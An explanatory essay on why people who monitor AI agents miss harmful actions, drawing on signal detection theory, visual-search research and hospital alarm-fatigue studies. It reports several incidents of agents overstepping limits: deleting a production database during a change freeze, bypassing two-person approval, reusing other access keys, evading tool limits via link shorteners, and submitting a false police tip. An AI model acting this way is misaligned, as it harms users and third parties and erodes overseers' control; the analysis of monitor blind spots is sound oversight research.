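# Surprising AI agent behaviour and the limited attention of the people who monitor it

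## People who watch AI agents and the limits of their attention

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text. Today it is usually a large language model with access to software tools, which it uses to run commands, edit files, send messages or operate websites. A person gives the agent a goal, and the agent works out the steps. Some of those steps can delete data, leak secrets or spend money, so developers and companies usually keep a person, the monitor, in a position to stop them. Monitoring is a control-room operator's job, but the monitor of an AI agent is more often its user, who wants a piece of work finished and supervises on the side. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is about this double role.

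Agents act faster than people read, and monitors can examine only a small share of what agents do. Checking an action that looks odd takes up a monitor's time even when the action turns out to be fine.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test in an online shop's software. She has set the agent to ask before every command, and for half an hour it makes only dull requests to read files and run tests. Then it asks to delete a whole folder with a command that can't be undone. She stops her own work, opens the folder and finds only third-party code, which the project can download again in a minute. One of the downloaded packages had a corrupt file, and deleting the folder was a blunt but reasonable way to replace it. She approves the command after ten minutes of checking. An hour later the agent asks to run a script that changes the structure of a database. She has approved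 the same script several times that afternoon, always on a test copy. This time the settings point to the live database, which holds real customers' orders, and the only sign of the change is one word in the middle of a long line. She is behind with her own work, looks at the request for a second or two, and approves it.

The story does not show that the first check caused the second mistake. She might have skimmed the database request even without the earlier check. A developer startled by a deletion might also read everything more carefully for the rest of the day.

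### Three ways to monitor an agent

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort the positions a person can occupy by what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a gate if the action waits for approval, and a switch if it goes ahead unless someone steps in. These positions are commonly called "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", though many writers use the terms loosely.

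Some monitors must approve each action before the agent can take it. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, long worked this way by default. Its users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Since August 2026, new sessions on several subscription plans have started with a model checking the agent's actions in place of a person.

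Approving an agent's request carefully takes more work than it appears to. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the monitor has to judge the step as an expert in the task would, foresee side effects, and remember what the agent has already done and what it is trying to do next. The request also interrupts whatever else the monitor is doing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how some developers read every request, while others save effort by skimming for the file name or command or by approving by default, though an unexpected request tends to get a closer look.

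Other monitors let the agent run and interrupt it when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains this change by noting that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. These monitors follow a log of actions, or the reasoning trace (the text a model produces as it works towards its next step), and pause or stop the run if necessary. They must keep watching even though there is usually nothing to do. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, add that someone who watches live faces the same mass of detail as someone who reads the record later, but must also meet a deadline. Sometimes the deadline is impossible to meet, as in Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car that brakes in an emergency before any person could react.

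Passi and Singh count approval points as part of real-time monitoring. When studying attention, it helps to separate approving from watching, because an agent waits if its approver walks away but carries on if a watcher does, and nothing on the screen looks different.

The remaining way to monitor an agent is to examine alerts or records afterwards. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes developers going through the changed code file by file, running tests, and asking the agent to fix what they find, after which they may have to read all the changes again. Other monitors may go through a day's logs, or a queue of alerts from an automated reviewer. Monitors can choose when to do this and take as long as they need, but any harm has usually happened by then, so a correction affects only the agent's later behaviour.

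Reconstruction is also slow. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one geography question about the birthplaces of American presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words. Nobody reads many logs of that length in a day, so the monitor first has to decide which ones to open. Where an automated reviewer raises the alerts, those alerts largely determine which logs the monitor opens, and a person may never see an action that triggered no alert.

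People in different oversight positions see different things. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a command that the agent writes later. Organisations can therefore combine positions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists approval checkpoints, live monitoring and batch review together because nobody can approve every action in a long chain.

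### Surprising actions and harmful actions

Whether an action surprises the monitor and whether it does harm are separate matters, which gives four cases.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | After editing a file, the agent runs the project's tests. | Told to "cancel my job" on a shared computer cluster, the agent cancels the job with the closest name, which belongs to a colleague. |
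| **Unexpected** | Asked to repair a test, the agent deletes the folder of downloaded packages in order to reinstall them. | After a login error, the agent searches settings files for other access keys and logs in with one meant for a different task. |

The deletion is a harmless surprise, meaning an action that the monitor did not expect but finds acceptable after examining it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) includes the same command in a test set of agent actions to catch over-cautious reviewers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the incidents behind both harmful cases, though the table's versions go one step further and end in damage.

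Whether an action is surprising depends on who is watching. A developer who often works with such packages would expect the deletion and hardly pause at it, while a newcomer might spend half an hour on it. The deletion and the login with a borrowed key may also look equally alarming at first, and the monitor has to spend attention examining an action before she knows whether it is harmless.

The cancelled job is the easiest case to forget. The user asked for a cancellation and the agent requested one, so nothing about the command is odd. The fault lies in who owns the job, which the command does not show. The database script in the opening example belongs in the same cell. A monitor who examines only what surprises her will examine neither, however alert she is. Anthropic's engineers describe a related difficulty with overeager agents, whose dangerous step looks like sensible problem-solving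 taken a little past what the user authorised.

### The vocabulary of detection

Psychologists who study how people pick out rare signals use four terms for the possible outcomes, and these terms fit monitors well. A hit is a harmful action that the monitor stops or investigates, and a miss is a harmful action that she lets pass. A false alarm is a harmless action that she treats as dangerous, and a correct rejection is a harmless action that she lets pass. The last term can mislead anyone who has used an approval prompt, because the monitor approves the action and rejects the suspicion that it is harmful.

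A harmless action is a surprise if the monitor didn't expect it, but it is a false alarm only if a reviewer flags it. A monitor may correctly let a surprising action through, and an automated reviewer with a crude rule may flag every deletion, including those that everybody expected.

A monitor's alarm threshold is how suspicious an action must look before she stops it or investigates. In a program, the threshold can be an explicit number. Turan's automated reviewer gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, lets everything below a set value run, and sends the rest to a person. Passing an action to a person for a decision is called an escalation. Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that a rule for escalation has to balance the burden of interrupting someone against the risk of letting the agent act alone. People also have a threshold, though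 not an explicit number, and it can change over the course of a day.

Two monitors may get different results for different reasons. One may be better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, because she knows the system well or because the agent's interface shows her the relevant facts. This ability is called sensitivity. Or both may be equally good at this but draw the line in different places, so that one stops anything slightly odd and the other stops only what looks plainly dangerous. The position of that line is called the criterion, or alarm threshold. Lowering it increases both hits and false alarms, and raising it reduces both. To get more hits without more false alarms, a monitor needs better sensitivity. In the opening example, a prompt that showed the name of the live database in large red letters would have raised the developer's sensitivity, while resolving to be more suspicious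 would only have lowered her threshold.

The remaining term is the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful. If 2 actions in 1,000 are harmful, a monitor who catches both and stops only 5% of the harmless ones is doing well, but she still raises about 50 false alarms. She therefore finds nothing wrong in 25 of every 26 checks. When harm is this rare, she learns from experience mainly that checking was unnecessary.

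### The attention budget

A monitor's attention budget is the amount of careful examination she can do in a given period before its quality falls. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives institutions that review AI output a simple way to calculate it. Let V be the number of items that need review, L the time one proper review takes, and C the reviewer time available. Reviewers can properly review every item only if V × L is no greater than C.

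If agents take 300 actions a day and each action takes two minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 600 minutes. A monitor with two hours to spare can cover one fifth of that. She must either leave four in five actions unread or spend an average of 24 seconds on each. The ten minutes that the developer spent on the deleted folder was enough time for five ordinary reviews. C also varies, since a tired reviewer has less of it than her timetable suggests. A reviewer learns about a false alarm within minutes, but she may not learn about a miss until the damage comes to light, if it ever does.

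This arithmetic doesn't show how a harmless surprise affects a monitor who has just dealt with one, and there are two opposing expectations about that.

One expectation is that harmless surprises wear out the people who monitor agents. Turan compares a reviewer who receives five escalations a day with one who receives five hundred. The busier reviewer nominally examines more, but by the three-hundredth routine request he is approving out of habit, and he lets through a dangerous action late in the queue. This habit of approving requests unread after many routine ones is called approval fatigue. Alarm fatigue is a related problem in which people respond more slowly or weakly after many alarms that needed no action. If this expectation is right, every harmless surprise makes the next dangerous action slightly less likely to be noticed, and developers should make agents predictable even where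 that rules out some good methods.

Harmless surprises may instead keep monitors alert. A person who watches for rare events tends to detect fewer of them as the watch goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Someone whose system has nearly always been right may also check it too little, which is complacency. Passi and Singh argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones for this reason, and Mitchell and colleagues hold that people lose the ability to engage with a system that never requires their input. On this view, the odd deletion was useful practice. An agent that never did anything strange would give its monitor no reason to look, so it would be most dangerous when it did make a mistake, such as cancelling the wrong job.

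Both could be true, depending on whether surprises come once a week or every ten minutes. A tired monitor who reads carelessly has lost sensitivity, while one who has learned that odd actions usually prove harmless may read as well as ever but have raised her threshold for sounding an alarm. Either monitor misses more, but a higher threshold also reduces false alarms, which careless reading need not do. Researchers who count only misses therefore cannot tell whether a monitor needs rest or better reasons to suspect a problem.

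## How a harmless action comes to look dangerous

The developer in the opening example stopped at the folder deletion because it did not fit her idea of how an agent repairs a test. She had watched the agent read files and run tests for half an hour, and had formed expectations about what it would do next. Surprise is a mismatch between an action and those expectations. Whether it is also a sign of danger depends on how often this agent surprises her when nothing is wrong, which she cannot see in the action itself.

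### Two measures of surprise

The simplest measure of surprise is surprisal, which comes from information theory. An action's surprisal in bits is −log₂ P(action given the monitor's model), so each halving of the probability adds one bit. If the developer gives the agent a 50% chance of running the tests after an edit, and it does, the surprisal is 1 bit. If she gives the folder deletion one chance in a thousand, its surprisal is about 10 bits.

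Surprisal alone is a poor guide to what draws a monitor's attention. Suppose the agent saves temporary output under a file name picked at random from a million possibilities. That name has a surprisal of about 20 bits, twice that of the deletion, but no monitor would stop to examine it.

Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi's *Bayesian surprise attracts human attention* (2009) avoids this problem by measuring how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs. The observer starts with a probability for each of several hypotheses, updates them by Bayes' rule, and compares the new beliefs with the old. The comparison is a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the hypotheses h:

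surprise = Σ P(h after the action) × log₂ [P(h after the action) / P(h before it)]

Suppose the developer is 95% sure that her agent stays inside the project folder when it runs into trouble, and gives a 5% chance that it looks elsewhere. The agent then opens a settings file in another folder. An agent that stays put would do this in 1% of such situations, and a wandering one in 20%. Her probability that the agent is a wandering one rises to 51%, and the surprise, which measures how much her beliefs change, is about 1.25 bits. A random file name produces no surprise, because both kinds of agent are equally likely to pick any particular name. A second file opened outside the project produces only about 0.7 bits, because she already thinks the agent is about as likely to be a wandering one as not.

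Itti and Baldi tested their measure on people watching video clips, and 72% of the viewers' eye movements went to places that were more surprising than average. Moving one's eyes around a screen is very different from reading a shell command, so the result is better evidence for the idea than for any particular number for monitors. Neither measure includes harm, so the deletion may teach the developer a lot about how this agent handles corrupt packages and still be harmless.

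### Automation surprises in the cockpit

Pilots had this problem decades before AI agents existed. *Automation Surprises* (1997), by Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings, describes crews of highly automated aircraft who asked what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. The flight computers had many modes, and the same input had different effects in different modes. Some modes changed without a command from the pilots, for example when the aircraft reached a set altitude, and a few letters on a display might be the only sign. Pilots who only partly understood a rarely used mode could go for some time without noticing that the automation wasn't doing what they expected, until the aircraft did something they could feel.

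Psychologists call it a mode error when a person acts as though a system were in one state when it is in another. In a well-known case, an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg in 1992. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in a mode where the same digits meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, which is several times as fast. The developer who approved a familiar script without noticing that it now pointed to the live database made the same kind of mistake.

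*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) connects mode errors and automation surprises with the conditions under which agent failures go unnoticed. It also points out that the older research dealt with trained operators of machines with fixed functions. A pilot can study a finite list of modes, whereas an AI agent works from a sentence or two of instructions and may take a route that has never come up before, and its user has usually had no training in supervising it. Hidden states and weak feedback produce surprises in both settings, but someone monitoring an AI agent can't prepare by learning its modes.

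### Where an agent's surprises come from

The mildest surprises come from unfamiliar methods. The agent does what the user asked, but in a way she would not have chosen, as with the package folder. These surprises lessen as the monitor gains experience.

Agents also surprise people by doing more than the user asked. For example, a developer wants one test repaired, and the agent also upgrades a library and tidies forty files. Wang and colleagues, who sorted 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure, call the serious form a boundary violation, in which the agent reaches or acts beyond what its users understood they had delegated. In one of their cases, from July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes. The researchers first kept a separate category for incidents in which users could not tell what an agent had access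 to, but they later merged it into this one. Whether an action surprises users depends on what they believe they delegated, so an agent can surprise them while using permissions it had all along.

An agent's extra work can be unwelcome even when it does no damage. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, cite a study by Pochampally and colleagues in which users often regretted delegating a task after the agent overstepped its authority, including when they rated the final result a success.

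Agents also surprise people by working around obstacles. If a download fails, an agent may fetch the file from another server, and if a login fails, it may try a different key. Users value this persistence because an agent that gave up at every error would be useless, but a workaround that breaks a rule may look much like a permitted one. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Amazon's agent Kiro was supposed to repair a bug and was running with an engineer's high-level permissions. It got around the rule that two people must approve any change to live systems, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about thirteen hours.

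An ordinary action can look dangerous when the log is incomplete. Suppose a log shows the agent shutting down a program that the monitor doesn't recognise. The agent had started the program itself two minutes earlier, but the log omits that step. The monitor has to reconstruct it before she can dismiss the alarm. A better log would have spared her the surprise, even if the agent had done exactly the same thing. Opaque mode displays in cockpits had a similar effect on pilots.

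Collections of failures are a poor guide to how common harmless surprises of these kinds are. Wang and colleagues excluded incidents in which the agent caused no actual failure or harm. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent departed from its user's expectations about how to carry out a task. They found such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories, but they warn that people tend to post about what is unusual or frustrating, so the count does not show how often such failures happen.

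In the follow-up study, 73 experienced users thought that the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice. Those who had met a particular failure before rated it as easier to notice than those who merely found it plausible, as we would expect if people more easily notice unexpected behaviour that fits their existing idea of what the agent might do. However, participants were giving opinions about described scenarios and did not have to catch failures as they happened.

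### Small effects and unacceptable actions

An action that turns out to have almost no effect may still be one the monitor should have stopped. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives several examples, in which the company's Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of their own web tool. Anthropic judged that the behaviour had minimal real-world impact and was much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

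Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through a police form. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and no detective followed it up.

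The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes how the police department criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. The company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

The false tip did little damage because a spam filter happened to catch it, but any count of harmful actions should include lucky escapes like this one. A monitor who judged actions only by the damage they did would record the tip as a false alarm, and might conclude that odd form submissions are nothing to worry about. The people entitled to judge whether a surprise was acceptable can include outsiders such as the police.

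The link shorteners pose a different problem. Shortening a web address is a routine action, and a monitor would have to know the tool's limits to find anything odd in it.

### Reviewers who disagree about the same command

Turan wrote a test set of 125 actions by coding agents, weighted heavily towards difficult cases, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing a person's approval and 31 as actions to block. Turan designed twelve of the safe actions to look alarming. They include deleting the package folder and reading a file called ".env.example". A file named ".env" often holds passwords, but the example version is normally a template without them. Four other alarming actions deserve a check, including a command that discards work the developer has not yet uploaded anywhere. That command and the folder deletion both destroy files, and neither shows whether another copy exists, which is the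 important difference between them.

To find out how far reviewers agree, Turan had language models play three reviewers and label the whole set: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The cautious and strict personas agreed fairly well, at 0.71 on the equivalent scale for pairs. The pragmatic persona agreed less with either, at 0.42 and 0.47, and labelled 87 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one.

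Much of this disagreement looks like a difference in alarm threshold, with the pragmatic persona's the highest. Some disagreement was inevitable because the personas had different attitudes to risk by design, and three human developers might agree more or less than the personas did (0.52). Still, the personas' majority label matched Turan's on only 74% of the actions, so whether a stop counts as a false alarm depends partly on whose labels the researcher uses.

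### When a surprise justifies an alarm

Even if reviewers agreed on what counts as harmful, a monitor would still have to decide which surprising actions to stop. Signal detection theory gives a rule for making that decision.

Let q be the probability that an action is harmful, given everything the monitor has noticed about it. If she lets it pass, her expected cost is q times the cost of a miss. If she stops it, her expected cost is (1 − q) times the cost of a false alarm, leaving aside the small cost of a check that does find harm. She should stop the action when the first amount is larger, which means when

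q / (1 − q) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

By Bayes' rule, q / (1 − q) equals the odds before she looked, p / (1 − p), where p is the base rate, multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is from a harmful action than from a harmless one. Substituting this and rearranging gives the rule in its usual form. Raise the alarm when

P(evidence if harmful) / P(evidence if harmless) > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

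The likelihood ratio, on the left side, measures how well the evidence separates harmful actions from harmless ones. The right side is the alarm threshold, which rises as harm becomes rarer and falls as misses become more serious.

Suppose two agents each perform 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. Nine of each agent's ten harmful actions surprise the monitor. The agents differ only in how many of their harmless actions surprise her, which is 1% for the first agent and 10% for the second. A miss counts as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and the table's unit is one false alarm.

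| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions that surprise | about 100 of 9,990 | 999 of 9,990 |
| Harmful actions that surprise | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Chance that a surprising action is harmful | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Likelihood ratio of a surprise | 90 | 9 |
| Cost if the monitor checks every surprise | 150 | 1,049 |
| Cost if she checks nothing | 500 | 500 |

The threshold on the right side of the rule is about 20, which means an action is worth stopping if the chance that it is harmful exceeds 1 in 51, or just under 2%. When the first agent does something surprising, the chance of harm is well above 2%, so a rational monitor investigates and catches nine of its ten harmful actions. The chance is well below 2% for the second agent's surprising actions, so she lets them go, and all ten of its harmful actions get through.

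The second agent's harmful actions are just as surprising as the first agent's, but they are mixed in with ten times as many harmless surprises. This result does not depend on the monitor becoming tired or careless. Turan's simulation adds another cause of misses, a reviewer who tires as requests pile up. Checking an agent's surprises stops being worthwhile at a fairly low rate of oddity, once more than about 4.5% of its harmless actions surprise the monitor.

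The result depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Turan's analysis uses the same ratio of 50 to 1 for actions that should be blocked, but only 5 to 1 for those that merely need approval. At 5 to 1, the line rises to about 17%, and the monitor should ignore both agents' surprises. If a miss is more than 111 times as bad as a false alarm, she should check both. Destroying a shop's customer records could easily be worse than 111 unnecessary ten-minute checks, so the rule may well favour checking the second agent too for the most dangerous kinds of action.

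She may not have time for that. At 300 actions a day, as in the earlier example, the first agent produces about three surprises a day, which take half an hour to check at ten minutes each. The second produces about thirty, which would take five hours, and she has only two. When she has no time to spare, each extra check also means leaving something else unexamined, so a false alarm does more harm and the threshold rises.

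More evidence can solve her problem. Suppose that half of the harmful surprises touch something outside the project folder, while only 5% of the harmless ones do. Seeing an action do this multiplies the likelihood ratio by ten, which raises it from 9 to 90 for the second agent's surprise, well above the threshold. The rule is difficult to satisfy when a monitor knows only that something looked odd.

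Base rates also explain one of Turan's results. In the 125-action set, a person ought to see two thirds of the actions. When danger is that common and misses do that much harm, the threshold for alerting a person falls almost to zero. The lowest-loss policy Turan found for the automated reviewer was to send nearly everything to a person. A reviewer adjusted to such a test set would raise far too many alarms in ordinary use.

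### Whether people shift their thresholds

Experiments on visual search show that people's thresholds move in the direction the rule gives, even though monitors don't calculate likelihood ratios. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures of objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It applies to a monitor if surprising actions are treated as the pictures and harmful ones as the tools. In the example, 8.3% of the first agent's surprising actions are harmful, compared with 0.9% of the second's.

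These extra misses could come from lower sensitivity or from a higher threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate the two. When targets were rare, observers' reluctance to report one rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies tended to have the largest effects and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

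Specialists also show this effect at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, mixed 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same hundred cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The images were identical, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap, though the clinic and the test session differed in more than the share of cancers.

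Harmful agent actions may be even rarer, and they may take many forms. Mitroff and Biggs studied players of an airport-screening game in which 78 forbidden items appeared at very different rates. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A monitor may similarly stay alert to kinds of damage she has seen before while hardly looking for new ones.

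Scanning an X-ray for a shape is different from working out what a command will do, and most of these experiments used still pictures. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* used moving displays, which are a little closer to a scrolling log. People again missed rare targets because they demanded more evidence, not because they gave up the search too early.

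The evidence is weaker for the part of the rule about the consequences of errors. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, higher rewards for rare targets helped people to find them, but frequency had the stronger influence when the two conflicted. Telling a monitor that a miss would be disastrous may therefore lower her threshold less than the rule says it should. Telling her how rare harm is may also affect her differently from seeing it for herself. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* cites evidence that expectations affect a search differently depending on whether they come from instructions or experience.

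Mind wandering is a rival explanation for why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. Someone whose mind has wandered tends to answer "nothing there", which lowers both hits and false alarms and can look like a higher threshold in the averages. But mind wandering should also reduce measured sensitivity, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable reduction across the studies they combined. Mind wandering and a higher threshold probably both occur, and a monitor whose attention has drifted needs a different remedy from one who has decided that odd actions are usually fine.

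Feedback makes the threshold shift larger. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, observers who learned after every trial whether they had been right became more reluctant to report a target than those who learned nothing. Without feedback, the shift can reverse in some tasks. When people sort items one at a time into two categories and one category becomes rare, they start to count milder cases as part of it. A monitor who never learned the outcome of her decisions might therefore come to find more and more actions suspicious. In more realistic search tasks, withholding feedback mostly removed the shift without reversing it.

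A person monitoring AI agents hears about her false alarms at once but about her misses late or never. None of the experiments reproduces this imbalance. It could raise her threshold for raising an alarm further than the true rate of harm justifies, because she can't count the harmful actions she never learns about.

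## What repeated false alarms do to the people who answer them

In 2010 a patient at a prestigious American medical centre died after a cardiac arrest. The bedside monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms beforehand, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014, *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*).

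The nurses may have stopped noticing the sound. They may have noticed it but assumed the alarm was false, as most were, or been busy with other patients. The term "alarm fatigue" covers all three explanations, and much of the research groups them together. The distinction matters because a hospital or software company that addresses the wrong cause will spend money and change little.

### Distrust, habituation and overload

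Learned distrust is the conclusion, drawn from experience, that an alarm is probably false because most earlier ones were. It is also known as the cry-wolf effect, after the fable of the shepherd boy, and it isn't always a mistake. As the base-rate arithmetic showed, a monitor may be right to ignore an agent's surprising behaviour if the agent constantly surprises her for harmless reasons.

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a stimulus because the stimulus keeps repeating, as when someone stops hearing a clock tick. The person doesn't have to conclude anything about the stimulus, so habituation can happen even with an alarm that is always right.

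Overload means having too little time to respond to alarms. An overloaded nurse hears an alarm and believes it, but she is busy with something that can't wait.

| | What one would expect to see | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned distrust** | Responses follow the alarm's record, and a genuine alarm makes people quicker to answer the next one. | More accurate alarms, or evidence shown with each alarm |
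| **Habituation** | Responses fade with repetition even when the alarms are accurate, and recover after a break or a change of appearance. | Longer gaps between alarms, or a varied appearance |
| **Overload** | Responses are slow whenever people are busy, and recover as soon as the work eases. | Fewer alarms, more staff, or a ranking by urgency |

If a hospital kept the number of alarms the same but made twice as many of them genuine, distrust should fall. Overload should get worse, because genuine alarms take longer to deal with than false ones, and habituation might hardly change. Few workplace studies have made such a clean comparison, so researchers have to infer from most of the evidence which process is at work.

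### Alarms in intensive care

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients. The researchers counted 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. But 381,560 made a noise, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm disturbances and found that 88.8% were false. Movement was one cause. When a patient brushes his teeth, most of the leads attached to his chest and limbs can show what looks like a lethal arrhythmia, while one lead shows a normal heartbeat. The bedside screen displayed only two leads, and that one was often not among them.

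The false alarms were spread very unevenly across patients. One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms the researchers examined, because the electrical signal from the patient's heart was weak in several leads and the device undercounted the beats. Another patient averaged 211 alarms an hour over six days, largely because nobody had adjusted the limits to suit a known condition. Nurses had good reason to distrust the alarms from these two patients, but not the alarms from patients in nearby rooms.

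Accurate alarms could be useless too. The researchers confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal heart rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. In the rest, the monitor had correctly reported something unusual that needed no action, as happens when an agent does something surprising but harmless. Hospital researchers often prefer the term "non-actionable alarm" because it covers both false alarms and true ones that need no action.

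### How quickly nurses respond

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They timed how long a nurse took to enter the room or look in through a window when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was present. They compared those times with the number of non-actionable alarms the same child's monitor had produced in the previous two hours.

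| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Response in intensive care | Response on the general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These times come from a statistical model fitted to 647 alarms. The table fits all three processes, though people often cite it as a clear demonstration of alarm fatigue. A nurse whose patient has set off eighty alarms has learned that this patient's alarms are usually nothing, has heard the same tone eighty times, and is probably busy. The sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were, and they described the study as exploratory.

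In the same group's larger 2017 study, which did make such adjustments, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). The researchers followed 38 nurses and 100 children, whose devices produced 11,745 alarms, only 50 of them actionable.

Nurses took 3.5 minutes to respond to an alarm when they had one patient and 10.6 minutes when they had more than two, which looks like overload. They took 5.5 minutes if the child had already had an alarm that needed intervention, compared with 10.7 otherwise. Learned distrust could explain this difference, since one genuine alarm is a reason to take the next one seriously, but such children are also sicker. Nurses in their first year responded in 4.4 minutes and more experienced nurses in 8.8. HealthExec's *Nurse response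 times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* also reports that response time rose by 15% with every hour of a shift.

The researchers suggested that alarm fatigue built up over a long period may matter more than fatigue from the last two hours. That is plausible if the fatigue is mostly distrust. On a ward where more than 99% of alarms need no action, an experienced nurse formed her opinion of them long ago, and another thirty false alarms in a morning won't change it. The two studies' results would then differ because the effect that the smaller one attributed to recent alarms came from how busy the nurses were and which patients they had.

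A slow average response time can also hide good judgement. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average. They responded to lethal arrhythmia alarms in 1.2 minutes. They also came sooner when no family member was in the room, presumably because a parent would call for help. The nurses seem to have used the type of alarm and what they knew about the child to predict which alarms mattered, and let the others wait. This conclusion rests on only fifty alarms, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the nurses had simply become numb to the sound.

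Evidence from emergency departments is similar. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) covers 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals over two months. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones in 132 seconds. When there were 100 more alarms an hour, staff took less than one second longer to confirm severe alarms and about 21 seconds longer to confirm the others. Staff under pressure apparently prioritised the most severe alarms. But part of the gap arose because severe alarms continued until someone confirmed them at the bedside, while milder ones stopped if the patient's readings returned to normal. The researchers couldn't tell which alarms were genuine.

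In both cases people could be selective because the alarms came with a usable ranking that distinguished, for example, a lethal arrhythmia from a loose sensor. In the 2015 study, however, the text message sent to a nurse's phone gave only the room number, so even an experienced nurse could not use it to choose between alarms.

### Attempts to reduce alarm fatigue

Hospitals have tried to reduce alarm fatigue for more than a decade without agreeing on what it is. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found no accepted definition; many of the publications gave none. Its proposed definition combines sensory overload, emotional strain and gradual desensitisation, so it covers most of what the table above tries to separate. The review counted 27 ways of measuring alarm fatigue, of which 16 were questionnaires and only four came from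 laboratory experiments. A nurse who reports on a questionnaire that alarms exhaust her may distrust them, have stopped noticing them, or have too many patients.

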